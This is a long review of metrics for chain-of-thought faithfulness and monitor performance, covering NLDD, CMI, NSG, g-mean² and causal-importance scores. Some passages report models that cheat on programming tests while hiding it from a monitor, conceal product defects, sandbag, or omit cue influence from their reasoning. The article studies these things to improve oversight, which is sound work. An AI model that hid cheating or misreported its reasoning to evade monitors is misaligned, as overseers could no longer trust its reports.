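The constant S measures how widely a model's logits spread over its vocabulary, averaged over clean runs. It is meant to make models comparable when their logits differ in size. Ye and colleagues use one S for all inputs because dividing each input by its own spread would exaggerate noise on inputs where the model has little confidence.

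That argument is reasonable for LD but makes no difference to NLDD, because the same S divides every term in the fraction and cancels. Any other constant would give the same score. The division by the clean margin makes the models comparable, but it also brings back the problem of near-zero denominators. Ye and colleagues exclude a sample only if its clean LD is below one millionth.

If there are two options and the corruption lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.99 to 0.90, NLDD is 52%, as in the opening example. But a model that samples its answer would still be correct nine times out of ten, and one that always picks the most likely answer, as the models in this study did, would be correct every time. The most likely answer changes only when NLDD exceeds 100%.

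Ye and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on bracket matching, school mathematics (GSM8K) and PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B both solved all the puzzles, but their average NLDD scores were 20.6% and 84.3% respectively. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of them with an average of −52.5%, so corrupting its reasoning made it more confident, which Ye and colleagues call "anti-faithful". But the change in behaviour may be tiny. If the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.99, a 52.5% larger margin raises it only to 0.999.

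They also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70% to 85% of the chain's length. This is the step, excluding the first, where corruption lowers confidence most on average. They suggest that developers could cut the steps after it. Their results by model and task support the range only loosely.

| Task | Steps | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 6 (75%) | 5 (63%) | 6 (75%) |
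| Bracket matching | 12 | 11 (92%) | 11 (92%) | 9 (75%) |
| PrOntoQA | 16 | 16 (100%) | 16 (100%) | 11 (69%) |

Only three of the nine horizons fall between 70% and 85%. On PrOntoQA, two models have their horizon at the last step, so there are no later steps to cut. Gemma's NLDD on the same task was already negative at its horizon, step 11 (−22.9%), and fell to −120.2% beyond it. Step 11 is therefore where corruption raised Gemma's confidence least, not where Gemma relied most on the reasoning.

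The test design also makes late steps look less important. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score for a late step may mean that the model ignores it, or that the intact steps before it were already enough.

### When the answer is nearly certain

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, measure the direct effect of the whole prompt, so they need no hint. They block the model's attention from the answer to the prompt, which leaves the answer only the reasoning to draw on, and compare the new answer probabilities with the ordinary ones. The comparison is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measured in nats. If the answer normally has probability p, has probability q with the prompt blocked, and has only one alternative, then

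KL = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q)).

A large value suggests that the prompt affects the answer without going through the reasoning. But on a small Gemma model that Jia and colleagues trained to repair code, the measure depended strongly on how certain the model was. They suspect that some values are large because comparing two sharply peaked distributions is unstable.

Suppose p in the formula is 0.999. If blocking the prompt lowers the answer's probability to 0.99, the KL divergence is 0.007 nats. If the probability falls to 0.01, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and at 0.0001 it is 9.2 nats. In both of the last two cases the model almost never gives its original answer, yet one direct effect is twice the other. An average over many answers can therefore depend heavily on a few where the model switched with great confidence.

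*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a related pattern. When the researchers changed GPT-2's final activations at a steady rate, the KL divergence stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

For models this certain, Jia and colleagues prefer a measure based on gradients. A word's gradient is how fast the answer's loss, −ln p, changes when someone slightly alters the model's representation of that word. The gradient direct effect is itself a share:

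Grad-DE = sum of gradient sizes over the prompt / sum over the prompt, reasoning and answer.

On the code-repair model, this share varied much more smoothly with certainty, probably because the effect of certainty cancels. With two options, every word's gradient is 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds. The factor 1 − p shrinks as the model becomes certain, but it is the same for every word, so the division removes it. Grad-DE then works like a share on the log-odds scale, although it starts from a log-probability.

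The gradient measure has its own weaknesses. It describes the response to tiny changes, which may differ from the response to removing a sentence. A longer prompt also contributes more terms to the numerator. Finally, the measure requires access to the model's weights. For evaluators without that access, Jia and colleagues suggest estimating KL divergences with an open model that reads the same text, though this partly measures how the open model uses the reasoning.

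A test of the gradient measures used science questions where a hint had changed the model's answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, while a KL measure of how much the answer depended on the reasoning ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. This is weak evidence for the gradient measures, because a measure that ranked two models at random would be right half the time.

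### Subtracting the damage done by the test

The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) uses log-probabilities and corrects for the disruption that the test causes. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model on the same question with and without reasoning in the prompt. At one layer, they overwrite the activations at the reasoning positions with activations from the run without reasoning. They record D_r, the drop in the log-probability of a reference answer.

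Overwriting almost any activations can disrupt a model. They therefore also overwrite an equal number of random positions outside the reasoning, average the drop over several draws and call it the control. With D_c for the control drop, the index is

CMI = (D_r − D_c) / (D_r + D_c),

or zero if D_c is larger. Suppose overwriting the reasoning costs 0.5 nats. If overwriting random positions costs 0.4 nats, most of the loss is probably general damage, and the CMI is 0.11. If the control costs nothing, the CMI is 1.

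The subtraction can remove too much, because the positions outside the reasoning include the question, which the model also needs. A model that relied heavily on both the question and the reasoning, and lost 2 nats in each test, would get a CMI of zero.

The index can also reach 1 when the effect is tiny. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues set the index to zero if the two drops add up to less than 0.0001 nats, and they use a denominator of at least 0.001. A drop of 0.002 nats with no control drop is above both thresholds and scores 1, although it would lower a probability of 0.90 by less than 0.2 percentage points.

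They call 1 − CMI "bypass", but they acknowledge that a low index doesn't prove that the model ignored the reasoning. The model may have copied what it needed to other positions in an earlier layer, or it may have two routes to the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that disabling one component has no effect if another can do the job alone.

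These tests used supplied text instead of the models' own reasoning. For StrategyQA, the text was facts, sub-questions and evidence from the dataset, followed by "Let's think step by step". For TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it was only that phrase. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues describe the near-zero indices on TruthfulQA as a "near-total bypass", but the low values may mean only that a five-word cue hardly affected the answers. On StrategyQA, the index averaged over all layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for the larger phi-4. The researchers attribute the gap to reasoning training, but they tested only 20 questions per model.

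### Which scale a deployment decision needs

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how many bad answers or actions to expect and how many a monitor would miss. Probabilities convert directly into such counts. In a million runs, lowering the probability of a bad answer from 0.99 to 0.90 prevents 90,000 of them. The same reduction in log-odds, starting from a probability of 1 in 10,000, prevents only 91. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* makes a similar argument for public health, where additive effects give the number of extra patients a combination of risks will send to hospital.

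Log-odds are more useful near certainty, where probabilities hardly move. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a prediction that rises from 99% to 99.9999%. This is an increase of less than one percentage point, or 0.01 nats of log-probability, but the log-odds rise by 9.22. Two models that gave a safe answer with these two probabilities would look almost identical in ordinary testing. But if a new instruction lowered the log-odds of that answer by 5, the model that started at 99% would give it only 40% of the time, while the other would still give it 99.99% of the time.

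A share measured in log-odds may also carry over better to settings with a different base rate. In the opening example, the hint in the prompt multiplied the odds by 9 and the hinted reasoning multiplied them by 11. If the base rate in the new setting is 1% instead of 50%, the same factors raise the probability to 8% and then to 50%. The reasoning's share is still 52% in log-odds, but in probabilities it rises from 18% to 85%. The factors may not stay the same, though, so a developer would need to test this.

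Some epidemiologists defend ratio scales for a similar reason. *Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children*, a study of a malaria campaign, argues that absolute differences are not always best for public health, because they become less useful as infection becomes rarer.

A release decision, though, should rest on a probability measured at a base rate close to the one expected in use. Log-odds can help developers anticipate how that probability might change, but a large shift in log-odds does not by itself mean many more failures. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects for yes-or-no outcomes. Evaluators can go further with little extra work by publishing the probability of the hinted answer in all four conditions, which lets readers calculate the share on either scale.

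## Scores normalised by room for improvement or by class

Some scores normalise by room for improvement or by class instead of starting from the effect of a hint. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) divides an improvement by the largest improvement possible. The monitorability score g-mean² normalises true cases and harmless cases separately. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* applied both scores to the same models in October 2026, and the two scores sometimes led to different conclusions about whether training had made the reasoning less useful for oversight.

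### Training models to reason more briefly

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so developers train models to shorten it. But a shorter chain of thought may leave out what an overseer needs to read. The study used three methods to train three open-weight models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on about 2,200 competition mathematics problems.

ThinkPrune cuts every response off at a fixed limit and rewards it if the answer is correct, so responses that are already short gain nothing from being shorter. L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalises the model for going over or under it. The group length penalty (GLP) compares several responses to the same problem and rewards correct ones for being shorter than the others. The study tested L1 with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens (word pieces), which together with ThinkPrune and GLP gives five trained versions of each model.

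L1 also made the models worse at their task. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 92% to about 70% at all three targets, while ThinkPrune and GLP kept it at 90% or above.

### Predicting the model's answer to a related question

NSG comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Their principle is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. For example, a model reads a description of a patient and says whether she has diabetes. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer, then guesses what the first model will say about a patient who differs in one or two respects. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. If a₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ its accuracy with it, then

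NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀).

A score of 1 means the explanation makes the predictions perfect, 0 means it doesn't help, and a negative score means it makes them less accurate. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and found scores between 11% and 37%. They mostly used explanations written for the user. The efficient-reasoning study used the same formula and datasets, but gave the predictors the chain of thought.

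| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15 trained versions. Shorter reasoning alone can't explain the drop, because GLP cut the length of Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 65% and the model's NSG rose.

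### The same score for one point and for twenty-five

Mayne and colleagues divide the gain in a predictor's accuracy by the room for improvement, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points. Without this division, a predictable model could never score well, however good its explanations were.

The division also hides how much the explanation improves the predictor's accuracy. An increase from 98% to 99% gives an NSG of 0.01 / 0.02, or 50%, and so does an increase from 50% to 75% (0.25 / 0.50). Over 1,000 questions, the first explanation corrects 10 predictions and the second corrects 250. An overseer could have predicted the first model almost perfectly without an explanation, whereas the predictor is still wrong about the second model a quarter of the time after reading one.

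The two scores also differ in reliability. If the explanations never turn a correct guess into a wrong one, NSG is the fraction of the predictor's errors that they fix, which is 10 of 20 for the predictable model and 250 of 500 for the other. The 95% interval runs from roughly 28% to 72% for the predictable model and from 46% to 54% for the other. A one-point drop in accuracy gives an NSG of −50% if the predictor started at 98%, but −2% if it started at 50%.

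Average accuracy without an explanation was between 62% and 75% in both studies, well below the 98% case. The divisor was therefore at least 0.25, which makes the averages much steadier than a share whose total effect is near zero. Normalising still changes how some models rank, as these pairs from Mayne and colleagues show.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Gain in points | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
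| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 10.0 | 32.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

In each pair, the second model has the smaller gain but the higher NSG, because it was already easier to predict. The differences are small and the intervals overlap, so neither order is certain. A clearer case comes from the efficient-reasoning study, where ThinkPrune and L1 with 3,000 tokens left Qwen3-4B with almost identical gains, 9.95 and 9.92 points, but scores of 29.0% and 26.4%. The difference in scores comes from how well the predictors did before they saw any reasoning.

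Physics teachers have used this formula since 1998 to measure how much students learn in a course, replacing the two accuracies with test scores from before and after. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) checked it on courses at 17 American institutions. The normalised gain was higher in classes that started with higher scores (a correlation of 0.43). Cohen's d, which divides the change by the spread of the scores, showed almost no such relationship. The researchers also compared men and women in 43 courses, and men started ahead in nearly all of them. Men learned more in 33 of these courses by normalised gain, but in only 22 by Cohen's d. Nissen and colleagues advise against using the normalised gain and recommend publishing Cohen's d with the raw averages and spreads. Their case depends on treating Cohen's d as the fairer measure, but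 it shows that dividing by the room left for improvement does not allow a fair comparison between groups with different starting scores.

### Errors that no explanation can remove

The divisor in NSG counts all the predictor's errors, including some that no explanation could fix. If a model gives answer A in 60% of runs on a question and B in the rest, even the best possible predictor will be right only 60% of the time. To find the highest possible NSG, the efficient-reasoning study sampled ten answers to each question and scored an imaginary predictor that always guesses the most common one. That predictor's NSG was between 64% and 73% for the untrained models, but only 47% for Olmo3-7B with L1 at 3,000 tokens.

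Falling ceilings accounted for more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 versions whose NSG fell. Olmo3-7B's answers about diabetes are an example. Before training, it answered yes for every patient with diabetic glucose levels and no for 99% of the others, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After training with L1 at 1,000 tokens, it answered yes in 91% of runs for diabetic levels, about half for prediabetic levels and a quarter for normal ones. NSG on this dataset fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, though the reasoning still gave prediabetic glucose as the main risk. The main change was that the model had become erratic. That is a serious problem, but a developer who took the drop in NSG to mean that the model had stopped describing its reasons would look for the fault in the wrong place.

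NSG also subtracts the harm done by bad explanations from the help given by good ones. Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 questions right. A set of explanations that corrects ten wrong answers and turns no right answers wrong scores 33%, and so does a set that corrects 20 and turns ten right answers wrong. Mayne and colleagues therefore also counted explanations that led all five of their predictors to the wrong answer. These made up 5% to 15% of the total, depending on the model. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the sexes were swapped.

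In the efficient-reasoning study, the untrained models' reasoning consistently lowered the predictors' accuracy, by two to three points, on questions where the model's answer changed. The average effect was still positive, so the gain must come from questions where the answer stayed the same. The results of Mayne and colleagues suggest why. Their predictors wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases where the answer stayed the same, and in only 12% to 20% when given an explanation. The explanations improved prediction, but instructing the predictors to predict fewer changes might achieve part of that improvement.

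It is also unclear how much NSG depends on the model describing itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. NSG fell by only two to four points, from 30–36% to 28–33%. The drop was consistent across all five model families, and they take it as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But about nine-tenths of the score remained, even though the replacement explanations came from models with no access to the original model's computation.

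NSG also depends on the choice of predictor. Calculated from the published accuracies, it averages 34% with Qwen3-32B as the predictor and 23% with the stronger Gemini 3 Flash, so normalising doesn't remove the advantage of a weak predictor. The efficient-reasoning study used only weaker predictors, because strong ones leave less improvement to measure. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a case where even the sign of the effect depended on the predictor. Explanations from models trained to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. However, Mayne and colleagues find that their predictors rank the 18 models in broadly the same order, so the ranking is more dependable than the percentages.

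### Where g-mean² gives a different verdict

To measure monitorability, the efficient-reasoning study added cues to prompts and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a monitor to judge whether the reasoning showed that the cue had influenced the answer. In one set of prompts, the user revealed political or personal views before asking for advice. The other set consisted of medical exam questions with an added sentence saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong option or that doctors most often diagnosed it.

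The score for these tests is

g-mean² = capped score × √(S₀ × S₁),

where the capped score is the one from MonitorBench, with the cue as the hint. S₀ is the fraction of runs without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and S₁ is the same fraction for runs where the cue was present but the model gave another answer. Papers use the name loosely. *Learning to Be Monitored* drops S₀ because it hardly varied between models, and *Monitorability as a Free Gift* describes a plain product of recall and the unflagged fraction, so their figures are not directly comparable.

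On the users' views, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its untrained version, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. On the medical cues, most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but L1 with 512 tokens lowered them by more than 0.2 on all three models.

With that tightest target, Olmo3-7B's NSG nearly halved and its g-mean² on the medical cues fell to 0.49. Qwen3-8B's NSG rose slightly with the same target, from 29.9% to 30.6%, but its g-mean² on the medical cues fell by more than 0.2. The monitor judged that Qwen3-8B's reasoning ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6%. The questions used for NSG contain no planted cue, so a model can stop mentioning cues without its NSG falling. With GLP, Qwen3-4B's NSG fell almost ten points, but the monitor detected the influence of the user's views about as well as before.

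Part of the drop on medical cues depends on the monitor's instructions. The monitor had to count a cue as not influential if the reasoning mentioned it only at the end, to confirm an answer already reached on clinical grounds. With the tightest target, such cases rose from 11% to 37% of Qwen3-4B's cued answers, and its g-mean² fell from 0.87 to 0.62. If the monitor had flagged every mention of a cue, the fall would have been smaller, though probably with more false alarms.

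### Why evaluators prefer g-mean² to F1

The older way to combine a monitor's successes and errors is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the fraction of flagged runs that really are harmful. The blog post *CoT monitorability* explains why OpenAI's researchers rejected it. If π is the rate at which the model misbehaves, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, then

F1 = 2πR / [π(1 + R) + (1 − π)F], while g-mean² = R × (1 − F).

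Only F1 contains π. The post describes five hypothetical models that are equally easy to monitor. Each has a recall of 0.99 and a false-alarm rate of 0.01, but they misbehave at different rates.

| Misbehaviour rate | F1 | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.66 | 0.98 |

The post gives the last F1 as 0.33, but its formula gives 0.66. With either value, F1 makes the best-behaved model look the hardest to monitor. F1 can also give a high score to a useless monitor. If a model misbehaves in 99.9% of test runs, a monitor that flags every run has an F1 of almost 1 but a g-mean² of 0. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) criticises F1 on similar grounds for language models used as judges, and recommends the average of recall and the unflagged fraction instead.

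These arguments have had some influence. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released OpenAI's code for g-mean² in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* and said the company would report monitorability results for its future frontier reasoning models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses g-mean² to compare Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size.

### Equal scores with unequal costs

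Leaving out the misbehaviour rate is a problem when a developer has to choose a monitor. Suppose a developer is comparing three monitors on a million runs, of which 100 are harmful.

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate | g-mean² | Harmful runs missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 10 | 99,990 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 1 | 179,982 |
| C | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 19 | 0 |

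All three monitors have the same g-mean² to two decimal places. Monitor B catches nine more harmful runs than A and raises about 80,000 more false alarms, or roughly 8,900 for each extra catch. That trade may be worthwhile if a harmful run could sabotage a power grid, but not if it produces a rude email. If 100,000 of the million runs were harmful, the g-mean² scores would stay the same, but B would raise only eight extra false alarms per extra catch, and almost anyone would choose it over A.

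F1 does not solve this. With 100 harmful runs in a million, F1 is about 0.90 for monitor C and below 0.002 for A and B, so the monitor that misses the most harm scores far higher than the others. The average of recall and the unflagged fraction is almost the same for A and B, at 0.90 and 0.905. None of these formulas accounts for how serious a missed harmful run is compared with a false alarm.

### Measuring misbehaviour separately

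Supporters of g-mean² can reply that it leaves out the misbehaviour rate by design. How often a model misbehaves and how easily a monitor notices are separate properties, and a developer should measure both. Evaluators also choose tasks that provoke misbehaviour, so the rate in a test is artificial, and an F1 computed there wouldn't describe ordinary use.

The efficient-reasoning study measured both g-mean² and how strongly the cues swayed each model, and its results show the value of keeping the two apart. GLP raised the effect of the "most common diagnosis" cue on Olmo3-7B from 0.25 to 0.39, so the model became easier to mislead, whether or not its reasoning revealed the cue's influence.

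The reply justifies removing the misbehaviour rate from the score, but not merging recall with false alarms. A developer needs recall to estimate how many harmful runs will get through, which is the number of runs multiplied by the misbehaviour rate and by one minus the recall. The developer also needs the false-alarm rate to estimate the reviewers' workload, but can't recover either recall or the false-alarm rate from a g-mean² of 0.81.

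The two properties may also be harder to separate than the formula suggests. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024) defines a score as independent of class size if it stays the same when a class grows or shrinks but the proportions of errors within it don't change. Training may change those proportions. Suppose a model produces 100 blatant cases of misbehaviour and ten subtle ones, and the monitor catches 99 of the blatant cases and two of the subtle ones. Its recall is 92%. If training removes 95 of the blatant cases and the monitor catches the remaining five, recall falls to 7 of 15, or 47%. The g-mean² falls by almost half, even though the monitor now misses eight cases instead of nine.

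Evaluators also have little to measure when a model behaves well. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) could not score its model on the one public dataset of this kind, because the model never misbehaved. Late in a training run at OpenAI, g-mean² for sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, appeared to fall. Guan and colleagues attributed the fall to chance, because the model had largely stopped sandbagging and many of its supposed cases were ordinary mistakes that the monitor had no reason to flag. With stricter filtering, too few valid questions remained to report a score. For tests with labelled misbehaviour, OpenAI requires only three true cases. A monitor that catches all three has a measured recall of 100%, but its true recall could be as low as 29%.

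## Whether the scores agree with known answers and with detection

A score can have a safe denominator and plenty of test cases and still measure the wrong thing. A direct check is to apply it to reasoning whose faithfulness is already known. Faithfulness is hard to establish because nobody can normally see the computation that a chain of thought is supposed to describe. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) therefore treats all existing faithfulness metrics as proxies. To get cases with known answers, some researchers edit a model so that they know why it gives an answer, and others ask experts to read the reasoning and label it.

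### Models with edited facts

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) edited a model in two ways, so that both versions gave the same answer for different reasons. When asked whether Rihanna is a singer, one version answers no because it was edited to treat her as a researcher, and the other answers no because it was edited to treat her as a lawyer. The explanation "she is a researcher" is faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A metric passes if it scores the faithful explanation higher, so random guessing would pass half the time.

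They tested seven metrics on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the metrics change the reasoning and measure how much the probability of the original answer changes. Early answering cuts the reasoning short, the filler-tokens metric replaces it with dots, and adding mistakes inserts an error. In these three, a large change counts as a sign of faithfulness. Paraphrasing rewords the reasoning, and a large change counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. The table gives the fraction of pairs that each metric ranked correctly on three of the four tasks.

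| Metric | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma | Multi-step, Qwen | Multi-step, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Replacing the reasoning with dots scored 0.82 on Qwen's factual explanations when the researchers put the new facts in the model's prompt, but only 0.46 when they changed its weights instead. On Gemma, this metric usually rated the unfaithful explanation higher. Paraphrasing was the most consistent metric. It beat 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model, five times by a statistically significant margin, but never exceeded 0.61. A metric that weak might help to compare averages over thousands of explanations,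 but it can't establish that any one explanation is faithful.

The test also has weaknesses. It counts a tie as a failure, which penalizes metrics that only record whether the answer changed. Filler tokens falls from 0.82 to 0.01 when it is scored only on whether the answer changed, mostly because the answer rarely changes for either explanation. The "known" answers also depend on how well the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each edited model's own explanation was more predictable to it than the other one. It nearly always was for facts, but less than half the time for the fourth task, analogies about capital cities, which the table leaves out. The main results also use explanations that the researchers constructed, not ones that the models wrote.

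### Expert labels

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithCoT-Bench*, used reasoning that models wrote normally. They collected over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, covering logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful, looking for justifications of an answer already chosen and for steps that don't connect. Shen and colleagues then compared the labels with eleven automatic methods, using Cohen's kappa:

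κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If a metric matches 70% of the labels and chance would match 60%, kappa is 0.25. Kappa has the same form as the normalised gain in predictability, so it also depends on the starting rate. The averages below are calculated from the published values for all 16 combinations of model and subject.

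| Metric | Lowest kappa | Highest kappa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes | −0.15 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Removing steps | −0.16 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Early answering | −0.15 | 0.39 | 0.06 |

The 0.54 came from Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. Adding mistakes reached only 0.11 with Qwen2.5-7B, also on mathematics. A language model that read the whole chain and judged its faithfulness did much better, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.67 on logic and mathematics.

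But the experts also worked by reading the text, which favours a judge that does the same. Their most common reason for calling a chain unfaithful was a skipped step, but a model can leave out a step and still rely on the ones it writes. In one example, a model traced the word "coma" to Greek and correctly answered that it never stood for a phrase. The experts labelled the chain unfaithful because it seemed to overturn its earlier reasoning without explanation. That criticises the argument but doesn't establish how the model reached its answer. The low kappas show that the interventions and the experts disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their labels stand in for internal reasoning that can't be observed.

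Scores based on reading the text also depend on how strict the classifier is. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) recommends that evaluators publish a range, such as a faithfulness of 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of one figure.

### Causal importance of reasoning

If no metric reliably identifies faithful reasoning, an evaluator might settle for a narrower question, such as how much the text affects the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure this with a score called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut a chain of thought off after each token in turn and make the model answer immediately. If p_k is the probability of the original answer after the first k tokens and p_T is its probability after all T tokens, then

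CIR = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T).

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probabilities and runs from 0 to about 0.69 nats. If the answer has a probability of 0.50 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.99 for the rest, CIR is about 0.10. If the probability is 0.95 before the model writes anything and stays there until it rises to 0.99 at the end, CIR is below 0.01.

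This score has no total effect in its denominator, so it avoids the extreme values of the proportion mediated. Yu and colleagues caution that it measures only whether the model uses the text, and an answer can depend heavily on steps too vague for anyone else to follow. They therefore added a second score, sufficiency of reasoning. Another model guesses the answer twice, once from the reasoning alone and once from the reasoning with the question, and the score is 1 if the two guesses match.

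### Training a model to write informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, provide a good test of how causal importance relates to detection, because they measured both before and after training. Their training method rewards reasoning that is informative about the output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an output. The reward for one pair is

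reward = [ln P(output after its own reasoning) − ln (average P(output) over all the sampled reasoning)] / length of the output.

Suppose a one-token output has a probability of 0.80 after its own reasoning and 0.10 after each of three other chains. The average is 0.275 and the reward is ln(0.80 / 0.275), or 1.07. If the output has a probability of 0.80 after each of the four chains, the reward is zero, because knowing which chain the model wrote doesn't help predict the output.

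Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for chains of thought that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain, to discourage it from developing a private code. They use no monitor during training, so the model has no particular one to learn to satisfy or evade.

One experiment used MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The starting model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, had been trained to pass the tests it could see while hiding its cheating from a monitor. Its reasoning often described a general solution, but the program it wrote just contained the expected test results. The new training raised the monitor's recall on cheating programs from 1.4% to 37.4%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead produced reasoning of about the same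 length, but the monitor's recall was 3.9%.

After training, the model also cheated in fewer programs, 26.6% instead of 86.3%. Out of 1,000 programs, the monitor would miss about 851 cheating ones before training and 167 after. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, it would have missed about 262 after training, so most of the fall came from the model cheating less.

The reward may be flawed because it could teach the model to copy its output into its reasoning, where the monitor could read it. On MBPP, Anwar and colleagues detected copying in 35% of chains after training, but recall fell only from 37.4% to 35.6% when they deleted the copied text.

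They also tried to repair models whose reasoning had become less informative after training for brevity, and reported the fraction of lost monitorability that they recovered. A language model graded the reasoning from 0 to 4. They recovered 79% of the loss in one version tested on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, and 56% in another tested on the science questions of GPQA. However, the grade rose by only 0.04 points in the first version, compared with 0.18 in the second. The first percentage was higher because the model had lost very little on MMLU-Pro, so the denominator was small.

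### Better detection without more causal importance

Anwar and colleagues measured causal importance on five benchmarks. For two of them, MBPP and a customer-support task in which a model had learned to hide product defects, they used models with damaged monitorability. The other three (HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench) consist of harmful requests, and for these they started with an ordinary model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. A separate language model judged how often the output agreed with the reasoning's conclusion.

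| Benchmark | Causal importance (nats) | Agreement | Monitor's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 0.022 → 0.135 | 7% → 79% | recall 0% → 49% |
| Customer support | 0.034 → 0.094 | 71% → 100% | recall 24% → 66% |
| HarmBench | 0.041 → 0.015 | 83% → 93% | balanced accuracy 63% → 79% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.051 → 0.048 | 71% → 77% | balanced accuracy 67% → 71% |
| SORRY-Bench | 0.042 → 0.044 | 84% → 84% | balanced accuracy 67% → 71% |

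The MBPP recall here comes from a smaller sample than the main result. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the fraction of harmless cases left unflagged.

On MBPP and customer support, causal importance and detection rose together. On the three sets of harmful requests, detection improved but causal importance did not, and on HarmBench causal importance fell by almost two-thirds.

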